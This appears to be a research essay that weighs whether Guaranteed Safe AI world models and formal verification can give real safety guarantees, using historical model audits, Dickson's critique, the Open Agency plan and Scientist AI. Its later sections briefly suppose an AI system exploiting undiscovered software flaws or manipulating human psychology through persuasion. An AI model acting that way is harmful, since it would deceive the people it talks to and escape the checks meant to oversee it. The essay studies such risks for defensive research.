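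However, most teams never tried. Myers's seminar, Nathwani's review of Pathfinder and the reviews at Vogtle probably came closest to trying. If we count only these three as failures, the upper limit on the success rate rises to 63%.

The table is also limited to models whose size and some construction details were published. Banks, insurers and armed forces keep many of their models private, and abandoned projects often leave no papers. The private models may have been audited better or worse than the public ones, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Searching for the largest models also favours those that are hardest to audit. A search for the most thorough checking would have found cases like seL4, where the checking succeeded but the subject was small.

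A tally of cases gives only weak support for a limit. The reasons audits are hard are better evidence. The number of possible interactions grows at least as fast as the square of the number of variables, and reviewers miss many errors, especially omissions. Both problems would also affect a new model.

### Broad subjects with short descriptions

Size can be the wrong measure, since NET-VISA covers the whole planet with a few formulas. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and stricter inspection probably account for some of the improvement, but theory also made checking easier, because an engineer can apply the same few equations to bridges of very different sizes.

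A better measure might be the length of the shortest complete description, which computer scientists call Kolmogorov complexity. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove a limit on verification. Once behaviours become complex enough, a fixed verifier that never certifies falsely cannot certify every behaviour that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. But a developer needs to build only one safe system that is simple enough to certify.

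The historical question is which subjects have short descriptions. Seismic waves and bridges have them, but nobody has found a comparably short description of how diseases cause symptoms, which is why the rare-disease network needs more than 150,000 separate links.

### Cheap AI labour

Myers's "person-century" is about 200,000 working hours. Ten thousand AI agents working at human speed would finish that much work in 20 hours. The agents may also keep improving faster than planners expect. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected.

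Besides labour, the CovidSim team lacked data on how people would respond to a lockdown, and no number of AI agents could have found that data in the existing literature. Cheap AI labour therefore undermines the historical comparison where the knowledge existed but people lacked the time to write it down or cross-check it. It makes much less difference where somebody first has to run an experiment, or where an AI auditor reports no errors and people have to trust it.

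### Arguments that good enough models are feasible

Many useful guarantees need only a small model. Dalrymple and colleagues list computer chips that work only in permitted places, hardware that stops working after a set time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them. A reviewer could plausibly read the whole model for such a device. The argument is convincing for these devices, which could limit the harm from an AI system whose wider behaviour nobody can model. It does not extend to approving a drug or an economic policy, because the specifications for those decisions are themselves broad.

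Larger models could be assembled from smaller ones, much as science treats a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Reviewers could then audit each module separately, but if they looked only inside the modules, they would skip every pair of variables that spans two of them. In a model with 1,000 variables in 20 modules of 50, that is 95% of the 499,500 pairs.

They can safely do so if an interface contract specifies everything that can pass between two modules and that contract holds. The processor and operating system can enforce such a contract in software, but nothing enforces one in a nuclear plant, where an earthquake can damage equipment in every module at once. Composition therefore works best where designers control the interfaces.

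A more ambitious argument is that many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would require it to predict what those plans would lead to. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if AI can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

However, an AI system can use a model that people cannot read. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one their own brain uses to recognise their mother. An AI system's knowledge of how to persuade people may be similarly hard to write as a program. The same document describes probabilistic causal models and sound abstractions of physics as still challenging to construct.

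A planner also has an easier job than a verifier, which must be able to assess any plan the planner might choose. The planner can pick a plan whose effects it can predict, and change course if something goes wrong.

Researchers might still narrow the gap between usable and readable models. Delgrange wants agents to learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one, and cites work that measured the error this simplification introduces. People could read the symbolic model and know roughly how far to trust it, at least in situations like those where researchers had measured the error.

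Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model at least makes these assumptions explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues go further, arguing that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

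This is a fair reply to critics who hold world models to a stricter standard than testing, but it doesn't make any particular model more accurate. A system can also be safe when nobody can prove it. About three-quarters of the 1870s bridges were safe for their first decade, although their builders had no good grounds for a guarantee. The argument gives no reason to think such grounds are always available.

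### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out some faults in the program, but not a defective transistor or a bad landing. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to 40%.

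Dickson is even more doubtful about biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell with two billion atoms, about the limit at the time. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would mean simulating the whole body for years, using starting data that nobody can collect. When Google scientists mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

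A commenter called this a straw man, because the 2024 paper also proposes narrower tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Ammann replied that a model that predicts only limits does not need complete starting data. Guarantees can also be yes-or-no proofs, upper limits on a probability or, at their weakest, estimates that become reliable only as computing power increases.

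These replies rebut the demand for a complete simulation. Doctors know that rabies kills without having simulated any cells. But the 2024 paper also proposes screening for any harmful sequence, and Dickson's doubts still apply to that proposal. Setting a useful limit on what an unfamiliar virus could do would require biological knowledge that nobody has yet.

Dickson also asks how a machine's owner could know that it matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden backdoor. Dalrymple and colleagues describe hardware made from simple verified parts, with a protocol that reveals tampering. This could reduce the problem, but someone would still have to inspect how the parts were made.

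Dickson predicted that major AI help would come only with superintelligence. That now looks wrong, since AI systems already write and prove large formal theories. But Dickson did expect AI to help with proofs, and considered modelling and specification the harder part, which they still are.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a milder view in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification as one approach among several but objecting that many papers over-claim. The largest programme in the field has cancelled or narrowed some of its aims, which lends that objection some support.

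### The Open Agency plan

Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture of December 2022, was far more ambitious than the current programme. People and AI systems would build a formal model of much of the world and agree on which outcomes to allow. They would then train an AI system inside the model and verify its behaviour before letting it act. The plan assumes that the model can cover enough of the world to end the period of greatest danger from AI, and that groups of people can understand the model as well as they understand existing science. Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

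Commenters doubted this assumption most. One, who had years of experience simulating quantum chemistry, wrote that researchers could not reliably predict whether a material would be a superconductor. Simulating a cube one nanometre wide could take days on hundreds of processor cores. A defender answered that the model would be a coarse projection of the world, not a detailed simulation. A coarse model needs less computing power, but somebody has to judge what it can safely leave out.

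Another commenter asked whether the model would have to include every undiscovered software flaw that an AI system might exploit. The suggested reply was that the model need only identify actions for which it cannot rule out an exploit, so that the system would learn to avoid them. This is coherent, but an exploit might seldom be possible to rule out when an AI system is doing useful work on ordinary computers.

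A sceptic who had discussed the plan with Dalrymple thought it implausible that the method could prove even a robot factory safe, and wanted small prototypes to expose such problems early. Dalrymple agreed that work should start with far simpler worlds. Two years later, a writer who had explained the plan sympathetically still named the lack of prototypes as the main concern. ARIA then invited proposals for prototypes set in video games.

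The AI Objectives Institute proposed a more gradual route, beginning with tools for decisions such as how to divide a budget. In the simplest version, the "world model" is a council of experts who write down what they expect each option to lead to. People can check these predictions, but they are hardly a formal model, and the institute lists building a formal model as an unsolved problem.

### Critics of Scientist AI

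Critics of Scientist AI have mostly raised other problems. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that they doubt the design would be as solid in practice as in theory, or would arrive in time to matter. An older objection was that customers want agents, which act, rather than a system that only estimates probabilities.

Bengio replied that a predictor without goals could soon work as a guardrail on existing agents, and could later become an agent itself by estimating how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal safely. He defended the design by pointing to the mathematical conditions under which his guarantees hold. He addressed timing by arguing that developers could reuse most of their existing data and techniques. His organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, while training a frontier-scale model from scratch would cost billions. He accepted that success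 was not certain but thought the stakes justified trying.

Wiblin also doubted that the design would be more capable than current AI, because if it were, companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. The worry about adoption has some historical support, because quicker tools replaced INTERNIST-1, whose consultations took an hour.

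The historical record is more direct evidence about whether people would notice a hazard missing from an explanation, a question that none of these objections or replies addresses. That question would become more urgent if the predictor were turned into an agent, because its errors could then lead directly to harmful actions.

### Narrow engineered systems

The pessimistic argument mostly fails for software, chips and simple machines, because people designed the parts, can read the specifications and can often control the surroundings. Even a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* who dismissed most of the proposal thought AI could help make software more secure.

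The prospects for larger engineered systems are less certain. One team in Ammann's £59 million programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. This seems a sensible way to look for missing factors. But the programme has cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA gave the rapid progress of AI as the reason, so the decision isn't evidence that the modelling failed. It does mean there will be fewer tests of whether the modelling works.

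A world model with adequate scope and a full audit is therefore realistic for a small device, and may be achievable for a warehouse or part of a power grid. A proof that a system as complex as a nuclear plant has a one-in-a-million risk would deserve much less trust. Reviewers kept finding shared causes of failure that the models of those plants had left out, even though the plants were also designed by engineers.

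### Medicine and biology

In medicine and biology, only narrow guarantees look feasible, at least for now. For example, a machine that rejects orders for listed pathogens needs little more than the list and a way to recognise when those orders are disguised or split up.

The record is fairly informative about broad guarantees, because several teams tried to model medicine broadly and all of them left out important things. AI could now do most of the writing and much of the cross-checking, so future models should be far larger and contain fewer contradictions. But their accuracy would still depend on experiments and patients' records, and people could realistically audit only small parts of them. Such models could be very useful to doctors and researchers without being reliable enough for a safety guarantee.

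### Society at large

No model in the table covers a society, so the record provides little direct evidence about whether a model could. CovidSim comes closest, but it covered only one disease in one country.

The more serious obstacle is that people respond to what an AI system tells them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked for even a sketch of a model that reliably bounds human psychology, or of a specification that would stop an AI system from exploiting it. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model allow for every way a person might behave. But someone might do something terrible after almost any conversation, so a verifier that had to allow for this would approve almost nothing. If the model ruled out such reactions, somebody would have to justify ruling them out for millions of different people, even when those people are talking to a system that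 may be better at persuasion than anyone who has studied it.

Even with cheap AI labour, developers therefore look very unlikely to build a world model of society that is broad enough and that humans can fully audit. They could still prove narrower things about a system that acts in society, such as which accounts it can use or how much money it can spend. Those limits could prevent some disasters, but they would not show that the system acts safely within them.
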